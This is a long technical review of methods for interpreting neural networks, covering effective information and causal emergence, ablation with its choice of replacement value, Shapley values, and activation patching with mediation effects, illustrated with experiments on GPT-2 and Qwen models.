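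Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, make a more general form of this objection. They call maximum-entropy distributions "an artificial addition to the analysis of a natural system". They compare Hoel's use of EI to channel capacity, the most information a communication line could carry if the sender used it as well as possible. A real sender may not, so the capacity describes what is possible rather than what happens.

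Mattsson and colleagues defend randomisation as the standard way to establish causation. They also argue that it samples possible states without bias and reflects how the network would transmit unfamiliar data. The second argument works for the input layer but much less well for hidden layers, where, for example, the ten copying units will always agree whatever the input.

A better reply, from Hoel (2025) in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, is that observed frequencies can hide a causal relationship. If a unit that copies its own previous state happens to always be 1, its recorded activity contains no information, although setting it to 0 would change its next state. EI is therefore suitable for measuring what a layer could transmit. Finding out what the layer does on a particular task requires interventions on that task's inputs.

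The full EI is practical to estimate only for narrow layers, because it requires counting the joint states of all the neurons in a layer. With 8 bins per neuron, 6 neurons have 262,144 joint states, and Mattsson and colleagues found that EI levelled off by 10⁷ samples in layers no wider than this. But the first layer of their digit network has 25 neurons, which have about 4 × 10²² joint states with the same bins, so ten million samples would almost never include the same state twice. An estimate from such data tends to be too high, because a state that appears only once seems to determine its output exactly.

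For wider layers they instead estimated EI_parts, by fitting a curve to results from up to 2 million samples and extrapolating. EI_parts can be calculated from pairs of neurons alone, but it misses XOR-like effects completely. Transformers are also a problem, because even GPT-2 small has 768 values in its residual stream at each token position, and deep_ei doesn't support the skip connections that carry the stream past each block.

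The bins raise the same difficulty as in the information plane, where the information in a noiseless network is infinite if the bins are infinitely fine. Mattsson and colleagues reply that EI settles on a definite value once the number of bins is fixed, and that the curve for a single connection has the same shape with 8, 16, 32 or 64 bins. This justifies comparing layers with the same bins, but the height of the curve depends on the number of bins, so the EI in bits is not a property of the network alone. In a layer of 30 neurons feeding another 30, however, EI_parts was about the same for different numbers of bins, probably because the other 29 random inputs act as noise and limit what one connection can transmit.

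### Causal emergence

Hoel's main use of EI has been in a theory of causal emergence, which he and his co-authors introduced in 2013. According to this theory, a coarse description of a system can have more causal power than a detailed one. Take a system with eight states. Seven of them lead at random to any of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. Its EI is

$$3 - \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 7 = 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

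Merging the seven states into one leaves two states, each leading only to itself, and raises the EI to 1 bit. The coarse description has higher EI because it omits random differences that have no effect on what happens next.

Eberhardt and Lee object that maximising EI can also merge states with quite different effects. In one of their three-state examples, the first state leads back to itself 70 per cent of the time, while the second leads to the first only 40 per cent of the time. The theory still merges them, because doing so raises EI from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits. They compare this to total cholesterol, which combines two kinds of lipid with different effects on heart disease. Raising total cholesterol has no definite effect until one specifies which kind is raised.

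In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel accepts that a theory of emergence should not depend on EI's assumptions, and replaces EI with two simpler quantities for a cause $c$ and an effect $e$. Sufficiency is $P(e \mid c)$, the probability of the effect given the cause. Necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when some other cause occurs instead. Emergence is the total gain in these quantities, or in closely related entropy measures, as states are merged step by step. Hoel still recommends treating all states as equally likely, but reports that gains also appear when states are weighted by their observed frequencies. The new theory also excludes groupings that fail to reproduce the detailed dynamics, which may rule out some of the mixtures that Eberhardt and Lee describe.

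The two versions can disagree because EI also depends on the number of states, $n$. Dividing EI by its maximum, $\log_2 n$, gives what Hoel calls effectiveness. Suppose that eight states form two groups of four, and each state leads at random to any member of its own group. Merging each group leaves EI at 1 bit, so there is no emergence under the first version, but effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1. Hoel's demonstrations use systems of about this size because larger systems have too many possible groupings to search exhaustively. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (Zhang and Liu, 2022) trains a neural network to find good groupings from data, but uses it to study other systems rather than its own layers.

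### Emergence in learned representations

Several studies in 2026 looked for emergence inside trained networks, mostly using observed activity in place of EI. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the next step of chaotic systems. It had 500 neurons with fixed random connections, followed by a narrow trained layer that summarised their activity. Their measure is

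$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(X^i_t;V_{t+1}),$$

where $V_t$ is the summary at time $t$ and $X^i_t$ is the activation of neuron $i$. A positive value means that the summary predicts its own future better than the neurons do when their separate contributions are added up. During training, Ψ first fell and then rose, while the prediction error fell throughout. Networks with higher Ψ tended to generalise better, including to chaotic systems that they had not seen in training.

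*Invariance before structure* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested which part of this curve reflects learning. Some networks were trained on scrambled targets, so that there was no temporal pattern to learn. Ψ still fell early on but didn't rise again, so only the later rise depends on the task. Ψ was also negative throughout, because the 500 neurons share a lot of information and the sum counts it repeatedly. A negative value doesn't rule out emergence, but it doesn't meet the measure's own test for it, so the study shows only that Ψ changes.

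In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) studied agents that learn by trial and error in six simulated environments, from balancing a pole to a two-dimensional survival game. They used a related measure of how much a set of neurons as a whole predicts about the future beyond what its parts predict. Its value early in training predicted an agent's final reward better than standard measures such as entropy. To make the calculation manageable, they divided the 64 neurons into two groups and averaged each, so any finer joint effects were lost.

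Hoel objects to using observed mutual information to measure causal influence. In a ring of units that each copy the one before, every unit always determines the next, but the observed information depends on how varied the starting states are. The studies of trained networks that rely on recorded activations share the weakness of probes. *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) does use EI, in a theory that covers grokking, the sudden improvement on new data that some networks show long after they have fitted their training data. It proves that a coarse description has higher EI than the most detailed one after such a transition, but the proof depends on several assumptions about how the system learns.

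## Removing a component: ablation and the choice of replacement value

Ablation, an intervention meant to remove a component's contribution, is the most direct way to find out how much a task depends on that component. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the behaviour and the inputs. For the indirect-object task, this means a set of sentences and the logit difference between the two names.
2. Choose the component, and the token positions at which to overwrite it.
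3. Choose the replacement value.
4. Run every input with and without the intervention, and average the difference in the measure.
5. Repeat the measurement on control components and with control values.

The choice of replacement value can affect the result of an ablation as much as the choice of component. In one experiment described below, the same 12 neurons accounted for a quarter of a model's preference for the right answer or none of it, depending on which replacement value the analyst used.

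An analyst can measure the effect of an ablation by comparing the ablated network's predictions with the correct answers or with the intact network's predictions. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, mainly use the intact network's predictions because they aim to explain the model, including its mistakes. Under this measure, an ablation counts as damaging even when it corrects a wrong answer.

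### Which component to ablate

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 144 attention heads, 36,864 MLP neurons and infinitely many directions in activation space. Whole layers are the easiest to test exhaustively, but each contains many features and has many causal roles. Mueller and colleagues recommend testing layers mainly as a starting point. For example, if ablating layer 9 destroys a behaviour, the analyst knows to examine that layer more closely but doesn't yet know what it contributes.

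Attention heads are also few, and are a natural choice for studying behaviours that depend on linking distant words. However, a head's output is a whole vector, and Mueller and colleagues report that heads almost always have several functions, so ablating a head removes all of its functions at once.

Neurons are much finer units than heads, and a network still has a finite list of them to go through. The usual objection is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, proposed the features of a sparse autoencoder as a better unit. For an activation vector $h$, the autoencoder gives

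$$h = \sum_i f_i d_i + e,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $e$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. (Most autoencoders also add a constant vector.) To ablate feature $i$, the analyst subtracts $f_i d_i$ and leaves the rest. Zero is a sensible replacement value here because most features are inactive on most inputs. An analyst who already has a direction $d$ of length 1, for example from a probe, can remove it in a similar way, by replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$.

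Finding features and directions requires training a second network or collecting labelled examples, and the result of the ablation depends on that network or those examples. The remainder $e$ can affect the output but has no interpretation. One concept may also be split across several features, in which case ablating one of them removes only part of the concept.

The case for neurons has become much stronger in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, using the output of the MLP block, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together, instead of the activations just before that matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, measuring before that matrix made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for ranking neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce nearly all of the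 model's preference for the right verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". Circuits built from autoencoder features were no smaller.

Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. But a reasonably complete circuit still had too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 by hand.

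In October 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that another 7 per cent have two related ones. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review.

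Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire followed the essay with experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested, then ablated the neuron and substituted activations that a model predicted from the description alone. In the range where neurons are strongly active, this undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

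Ablation can give clear results even when a neuron is polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but does only one of these on any one prompt. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. An analyst who ablates the "John" neuron on Bible questions will therefore get a clear result, but it will apply only to Bible questions.

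Neurons are now a reasonable default unit for work on MLP blocks. They are part of the network itself, so ablating them leaves no unexplained remainder and requires no extra training. Features are still useful when a concept is spread over many neurons.

### What to write in its place

Let $c(x)$ be the component's activation on input $x$, let $M(x)$ be the network's output, and let $M(x;\mathrm{do}(c=a))$ be its output when the analyst sets the component to $a$. There are five common ways to choose $a$.

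| Ablation | Value written in | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | How much does the behaviour depend on the component contributing anything at all? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[c(X')]$, the average over a reference set | How much does it depend on the component varying from input to input? |
| Resample | $c(X')$ for a random other input $X'$ | What happens if the component has its value for the wrong input? |
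| Gaussian noise | $c(x)+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$ | How exact does the activation have to be? |
| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that does the least damage | How well could the rest of the network do with no information from the component? |

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the current input. By this definition, adding Gaussian noise is only a partial ablation, because the result still depends on the original activation.

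Suppose two neurons feed into the output, each with a weight of 1. Neuron A is always 2.5. Neuron B is 0 on half of the inputs and 5 on the other half. The table gives the average size of the change in the output from ablating each neuron alone.

| Ablation | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 0 | 2.5 |
| Resample | 0 | 2.5 |
| Gaussian noise ($\sigma = 1$) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
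| Optimal | 0 | 2.5 |

Under zero ablation the two neurons look equally important, although A can't help the network tell any two inputs apart. Zero ablation correctly shows that the output drops by 2.5 without A. But A acts as a fixed offset, and a large effect under zero ablation can come from either an offset or information about the input. Noise also gives both neurons the same score, but only because their weights are equal.

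Mean ablation and resampling affect B differently. The mean, 2.5, is off by 2.5 on every input, while a resampled value is correct half the time and off by 5 the other half. The average absolute change is 2.5 for both, but the average squared change is 6.25 for mean ablation and 12.5 for resampling. More generally, resampling produces twice the average squared error of mean ablation whenever the component's effect on the output is linear.

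Zero has no special meaning for most components. Mueller and colleagues point out that a neuron's usual activation may be far from zero, so setting it to zero gives later layers a value they are not adapted to. The mean is usually closer to ordinary values, but it depends on the reference set. The invented head Q from the indirect-object example raises the scores of both names equally. If it does this on every indirect-object sentence, its average output over those sentences also raises both scores, so mean ablation leaves the effect in place. Replacing its output with an average over general text would remove most of the effect.

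The mean can also be a value that the component never takes. Suppose a neuron is −1 or 1 equally often, and the next layer squares it, so the result is always 1. Replacing the neuron's value with its mean, 0, changes the result to 0. Resampling would show no effect, since it replaces the value with −1 or 1.

Resampled values are ones the component produces on real inputs, but they may not fit the rest of the network's state. Suppose a head signals that John is the repeated name, and the analyst replaces its activation with one from a sentence in which Tom is repeated. Later heads then receive evidence about a name that isn't in the original sentence. Li and Janson call this harm spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that the component supplied. A test of a component's importance should measure only deletion, but every replacement value risks some spoofing.

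### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's solution is to search for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[L\big(M(X;\mathrm{do}(c=a)),\, M(X)\big)\big],$$

where $L$ is a loss that measures how far the ablated network's output is from the original. The search starts at the mean and uses gradient descent, the standard training method, with all the network's weights fixed.

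No total ablation can do less damage than $a^*$. Suppose that another method writes in a random value $A$. Because $A$ is independent of the input, its expected damage is an average over constants, $\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]$. Each constant does at least as much damage as $a^*$, so the average does too:

$$\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \ge g(a^*).$$

The other method removes no more information about the input than $a^*$ does. Li and Janson therefore attribute all of its extra damage to spoofing.

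They tested this on the indirect-object task by ablating the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time. For comparison, they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names. This keeps most of the context the same.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median) |
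|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as necessary. It also ranked components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, while optimal ablation gave the closest ranking. Counterfactual ablation is a sensible standard for this task, but it needs matched pairs of sentences, which are hard to construct for many behaviours. Optimal ablation only needs a set of inputs.

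This method also has weaknesses. A component with a constant output always gets a score of zero, even if the network fails without it, because the method defines importance as information about the input. An analyst who wants to know whether the component can be deleted needs zero ablation instead. The definition also doesn't require $a^*$ to be close to the component's ordinary values, so the search could find an unusual value that improves performance by pushing later layers in a helpful direction. The component would then look less important than it is.

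### Twelve neurons that passed the usual checks

Group ablations often come with only one control, a group of random neurons. Goodfire published a typical example from Qwen3-32B, which answers "Scar" to a riddle based on *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When it removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, considers the random control appropriate but notes that Goodfire didn't report in its public write-up which intervention it used to remove the neurons.

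Yavuz tested how much this kind of evidence can establish, using the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, the logit difference between the two letters. The first experiment ablated each neuron in layers 14 and 21 separately by setting its activation to zero at the last token of the prompt. Yavuz then selected the six neurons with the largest effects and the next six as ranked by an estimate, the neuron's activation multiplied by the derivative of the margin with respect to that activation, and ablated all 4,096 subsets of these 12 neurons.

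| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation of the 12 neurons | Margin falls by 27% |
| Zero ablation of 12 random neurons from the same layers | No change |
| Effects of subsets predicted by adding up single effects | $R^2 = 0.99$ |
| Effects of subsets compared between original and rephrased questions | Rank correlation of 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Zero ablation of the same 12 neurons on ten new questions | Margin falls by 24% |
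| Mean ablation, using other capital questions | No change |
| Resampling from questions with the same right letter | No change |
| Resampling from questions with the other right letter | Margin rises by 1% |

The first five results look like strong evidence that the group helps the model recall capitals. The effect was large and specific to these neurons, it held for new questions, and the neurons' contributions added up almost perfectly. The same neuron in layer 14 was the strongest for all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the two options.

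The last three results show that the neurons didn't carry information about Paris or the right letter. Replacing their activations with those from a question about another capital didn't reduce the margin, and neither did using values from questions with the other letter. The activations were almost the same on every question. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12, which makes these neurons real examples of neuron A.

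A constant signal easily passes the other checks. Its effect carries over to new questions because it is the same on every question. Random neurons are a weak comparison because few of them have a large constant activation that the output depends on. The selection method made such a result more likely because its estimate multiplies the derivative by the whole activation, a factor of about 2.5. The difference in activation between two questions would have given a factor of about 0.1.

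Removing the neurons did lower the margin, whichever letter was right, so they can't simply have favoured A or B. They may have made later layers respond more strongly to whatever evidence was there, but Yavuz didn't test this.

A random control and a content-matched control therefore test different things. The random control applies the same intervention to other neurons, to check whether any group of this size would have the same effect. Ideally the analyst tries many random groups, to see how unusual the chosen one is. Yavuz used one per question. The content-matched control keeps the chosen neurons and replaces their activations with values from inputs that differ only in content. It tests whether the behaviour depends on what the neurons represent about this input. In a second experiment by Yavuz, with two-step riddles, values from other riddles did disrupt the answer.

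A content-matched control can detect only what differs between the inputs. All the capital questions had the same format, so a neuron that signals "answer with a letter" would have had the same activation on all of them, and resampling would not have revealed its effect. To test for such a signal, the analyst would have to take replacement values from questions in another format.

Taking the replacement activation from an input that more closely matches the original makes the test more precise but less complete. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Setting it to zero may lower the score of "is" relative to "are" after "The dog", although the neuron has no general role in verb agreement. Swapping in activations from "The dogs" would not identify this neuron as relevant if it responds equally to singular and plural, but it would also miss components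 needed for agreement in both cases.

### Ablating groups

In Yavuz's capital experiment, the effects of ablating single neurons added up, but often they don't. For example, suppose a network has three components, P, Q and R, and outputs 1 if P and at least one of Q and R are active, and 0 otherwise. All three are active on the input under study, and ablating a component switches it off. Ablating P alone reduces the output from 1 to 0. Ablating Q or R alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both reduces it to 0. The individual effects of Q and R therefore add up to 0, although their joint effect is 1.

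The sum can also be too high. In the "and" network from the beginning, ablating either node lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the single effects sum to 2, but ablating both nodes also lowers the output by only 1. The difference between the joint effect of two components and the sum of their single effects is their interaction, which we measure in the next section. Some interactions arise because later components change what they do after an ablation.

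Analysts can study larger groups with little computation by ablating components cumulatively, as Amjad and colleagues did, and recording the performance at each step. Removing the least important components first shows how few are enough for the behaviour, while removing the most important first shows how few removals destroy it. But the result depends on the order. Although Q and R are interchangeable, the output disappears when R is removed in the order Q, R, P, and when Q is removed in the order R, Q, P.

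Tigges and colleagues used this kind of test to argue that language models rely on few neurons at a time. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP blocks. For each token, they set the least active 92.2 per cent of neurons in those blocks to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The neurons that matter differ from token to token, so this result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92 per cent of its neurons.

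The figure also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share for reading a model's computation neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, which is encouraging, but because many are involved, ablating one at a time can miss most of what supports a fact.

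### Sharing out a joint effect

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide a joint effect among components without depending on any one order of restoring them. The calculation starts with every component ablated and restores them one at a time, crediting each with the improvement when it returns. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, of which there are six for P, Q and R.

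| Order of restoring | Component that switches the output on |
|---|---|
| P, Q, R | Q |
| P, R, Q | R |
| Q, P, R | P |
| Q, R, P | P |
| R, P, Q | P |
| R, Q, P | P |

P switches the output on in four of the six orders, and Q and R in one each. Their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to the full effect of 1. Single ablations would have given 1, 0 and 0, with no credit at all for Q and R. In general, for a set $N$ of $n$ components, the value of component $i$ is

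$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the network's performance when only the components in $S$ are intact. When effects add up exactly, each component makes the same difference in every order, and its Shapley value equals its single-ablation effect.

Because Shapley values average over orders of removal, they don't show how components work together. Each node has a Shapley value of 1/2 both in the "or" network, where either node can produce the output alone, and in the "and" network, where both are needed. Anyone planning to remove a component would need to know which kind of network it is in, so Shapley values are better for ranking components than for explaining how they interact.

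Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs the network's performance with every subset of components, which means 4,096 runs over the data for 12 neurons and is impossible for all the heads of GPT-2 small. The usual workaround is to sample random orders of the components, but each order still takes one run per component. A thousand orders would therefore take a thousand times as many runs as single ablations, or about 37 million for the MLP neurons of GPT-2 small. Neuron Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou published in 2020, assigns Shapley values to individual neurons. Li and Janson list it among the methods that use mean ablation.

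Averaging over orders doesn't remove the need to choose a replacement value, because $v(S)$ depends on what the analyst writes into the missing components. For Yavuz's 12 neurons, the Shapley values would sum to 27 per cent of the margin under zero ablation and almost nothing under resampling.

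## Copying activations between runs: activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another input, as resampling does, but the analyst chooses an input that differs from the original in one respect instead of drawing one at random. The effect then depends only on how the component responds to that difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt locates components that track the language, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates those that track the landmark.

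### Three forward passes

The basic experiment runs the network three times:

1. In the clean run, the network processes the original prompt and the analyst saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered prompt that has a different answer.
3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the analyst overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. Later components compute as usual.

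For the indirect-object sentence, a suitable corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should be completed with "John". Here are invented scores for patching one attention head. The logit difference is always the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

| Run | "Mary" | "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | 11.5 | 15.0 | −3.5 |
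| Corrupted, with the head's clean activation | 13.0 | 13.7 | −0.7 |

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the standard recovery score, which divides the improvement by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$R = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}} = \frac{-0.7 + 3.5}{3.5 + 3.5} = 0.4.$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The score is negative if the head's clean activation favours the wrong name.

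### Noising and denoising

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is called denoising. In noising, the analyst copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much the result gets worse. If noising the same head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.4, the loss is 2.1 out of 7, or 0.3, whereas denoising gave 0.4.

Denoising is the test for sufficiency described earlier, and noising is a test for necessity. Noising therefore finds both nodes in the "and" network and denoising finds neither, while the reverse is true in the "or" network. In the "and" case, the patched component may contain the relevant information but have no effect without a second component. An unchanged output after denoising therefore doesn't show that the information is elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), which presents interpretability methods to non-experts, treats it as a sign that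 it is.

Denoising can also restore the correct answer without identifying most of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Noising identifies both components, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, because its saved activation already reflects the head's effect in the clean run. Denoising the head alone does nothing, since the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Peace".

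### Mediation effects

Causal mediation analysis defines these measurements exactly. A treatment such as a drug might prevent heart attacks partly through a mediator, such as lower blood pressure, and partly in other ways. In a network, the treatment is the switch from the corrupted to the clean prompt, the mediator is a component $M$, and its bypass $B$ is everything that carries the effect of that switch without passing through $M$.

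The definitions below follow *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026). The clean input is $a$, the corrupted input is $a'$, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output on the clean input when $M$ is given its activation from the corrupted input. The last column applies the definitions to the invented head.

| Effect | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | $Y(a) - Y(a')$ | 7.0 |
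| Pure indirect effect (PIE), measured by denoising | $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$ | 2.8 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE), measured by noising | $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$ | 2.1 |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$ | 4.9 |
| Interaction (INT) | NIE − PIE | −0.7 |

The PIE comes from switching only the component to its clean state, and the PDE from switching only the bypass. The interaction is whatever they do together beyond the sum of their separate effects, so

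$$TE = PIE + PDE + INT.$$

In the example, 2.8 + 4.9 − 0.7 = 7.0. Other authors use these names differently. Pearl's original "natural indirect effect" is the PIE here, and Mueller and colleagues' "indirect effect" is the NIE.

Now suppose that $M$ and $B$ are both 0 on the corrupted input and 1 on the clean one.

| Output | TE | PIE | NIE | PDE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ AND $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
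| $M$ OR $B$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $2M + B$ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With AND, switching $M$ alone has no effect, so the whole effect comes from the interaction. With OR, either switch alone produces the full effect, so adding the two counts it twice, and the interaction of −1 corrects for this. When the effects are additive, noising and denoising give the same result.

### Why every component has a bypass

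An attention head only adds its output to the residual stream. What was already in the stream passes the head unchanged, and the other heads in the layer add their own outputs, so a change in the prompt reaches later layers both through the head and around it. Because those layers are nonlinear, the effect of the head's output generally depends on what else is in the stream.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

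$$INT = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component's output and in its bypass between the two prompts. The matrix $\bar{H}$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the states between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the prompts don't change the component or its bypass, or if everything after the component is linear. The AND example can be written as the product $MB$. Its mixed second derivative is 1 and both changes are 1, which gives an interaction of 1.

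They then measured the NIE and PIE of every attention head in several models and compared the two rankings. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
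| Indirect object | Same two names, swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | Starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three new names | 0.509 |

The agreement was sometimes much worse in larger models, falling to 0.15 for the indirect-object task with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL. Comparisons between tasks are weak evidence about the effect of distance, because the tasks differ in other ways too. The two indirect-object rows are better evidence because only the corrupted prompt changed between them. In a more direct test, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

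The following heads from the indirect-object circuit show how much the rankings can differ when the corrupted prompt has three new names. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the remaining name to the output | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Copies the remaining name to the output | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
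| 8.6 | Steers copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 11.10 | Works against the right name | −0.85 (143) | −0.83 (143) | 0.02 |

Head 5.5 behaves like the AND example. Its clean activation helps later heads identify the repeated name, but they have no "Mary" to copy because the corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Heads 9.9 and 9.6 have the opposite pattern. Denoising them adds evidence for "Mary" to a run that has none. Noising them has a much smaller effect, partly because other components compensate, which a later section covers. Head 11.10 is in the last layer, so only one MLP block and the final layer normalisation can create an interaction. The circuit's three heads in that layer have the smallest interactions of all 26.

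Noising alone would therefore rank head 9.6 among the most harmful heads, and denoising alone would mostly miss the heads that detect the repeated name. Patching in both directions solves this but takes one extra run per component. Choosing more similar prompts reduces the interaction but can also hide components. When the two names are swapped, for example, head 5.5 falls outside the top 26 even with noising.

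Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, so that they know the right answer. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component. A method can therefore do well on these networks and still fail on a trained language model.

### Interactions between components

The interaction in the tables above is between one component and everything around it, but two components can also interact with each other, as in the earlier examples of joint ablation. In GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit, ablating MLP block 1 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating block 2 alone lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that the blocks partly do the same job, so each matters more when the other is missing.

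Heads 8.6 and 5.5 have an interaction of −0.503 on the indirect-object task. Noising them separately costs 1.214 and 1.082, but noising both costs about 1.79 instead of 2.30. Head 8.6 relies on information from head 5.5, so once one of them is gone, the other has less left to contribute. (The signs are the reverse of those for INT, because this calculation starts from the intact network and removes components.)

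Interactions between heads can be so large that ablating more heads does less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with their outputs on a prompt with three new names, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did the same to all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The smaller ablation did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them too raises the logit difference by about 1.08. The damage from ablating a circuit therefore doesn't measure how much the circuit contributes, because it also includes the effect of the remaining heads when the circuit is missing.

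Patching components one at a time may not reveal these dependencies. Suppose that $B$ normally copies $A$ and both are 0. Two possible mechanisms are

$$Y_1 = A + B, \qquad Y_2 = A + B + A(B - A).$$

The extra term is zero if an analyst patches only $A$, because $B$ copies it, and also if the analyst patches only $B$, because $A$ is still 0. The mechanisms differ only when the analyst sets $A$ and $B$ independently. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, $Y_1$ is 1 and $Y_2$ is 0.

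Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study this problem in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In a trained network $B$ never follows $A$ exactly, so single patches carry some information about such a term. But in 171 of 185 runs, patching both components together made the term more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square.

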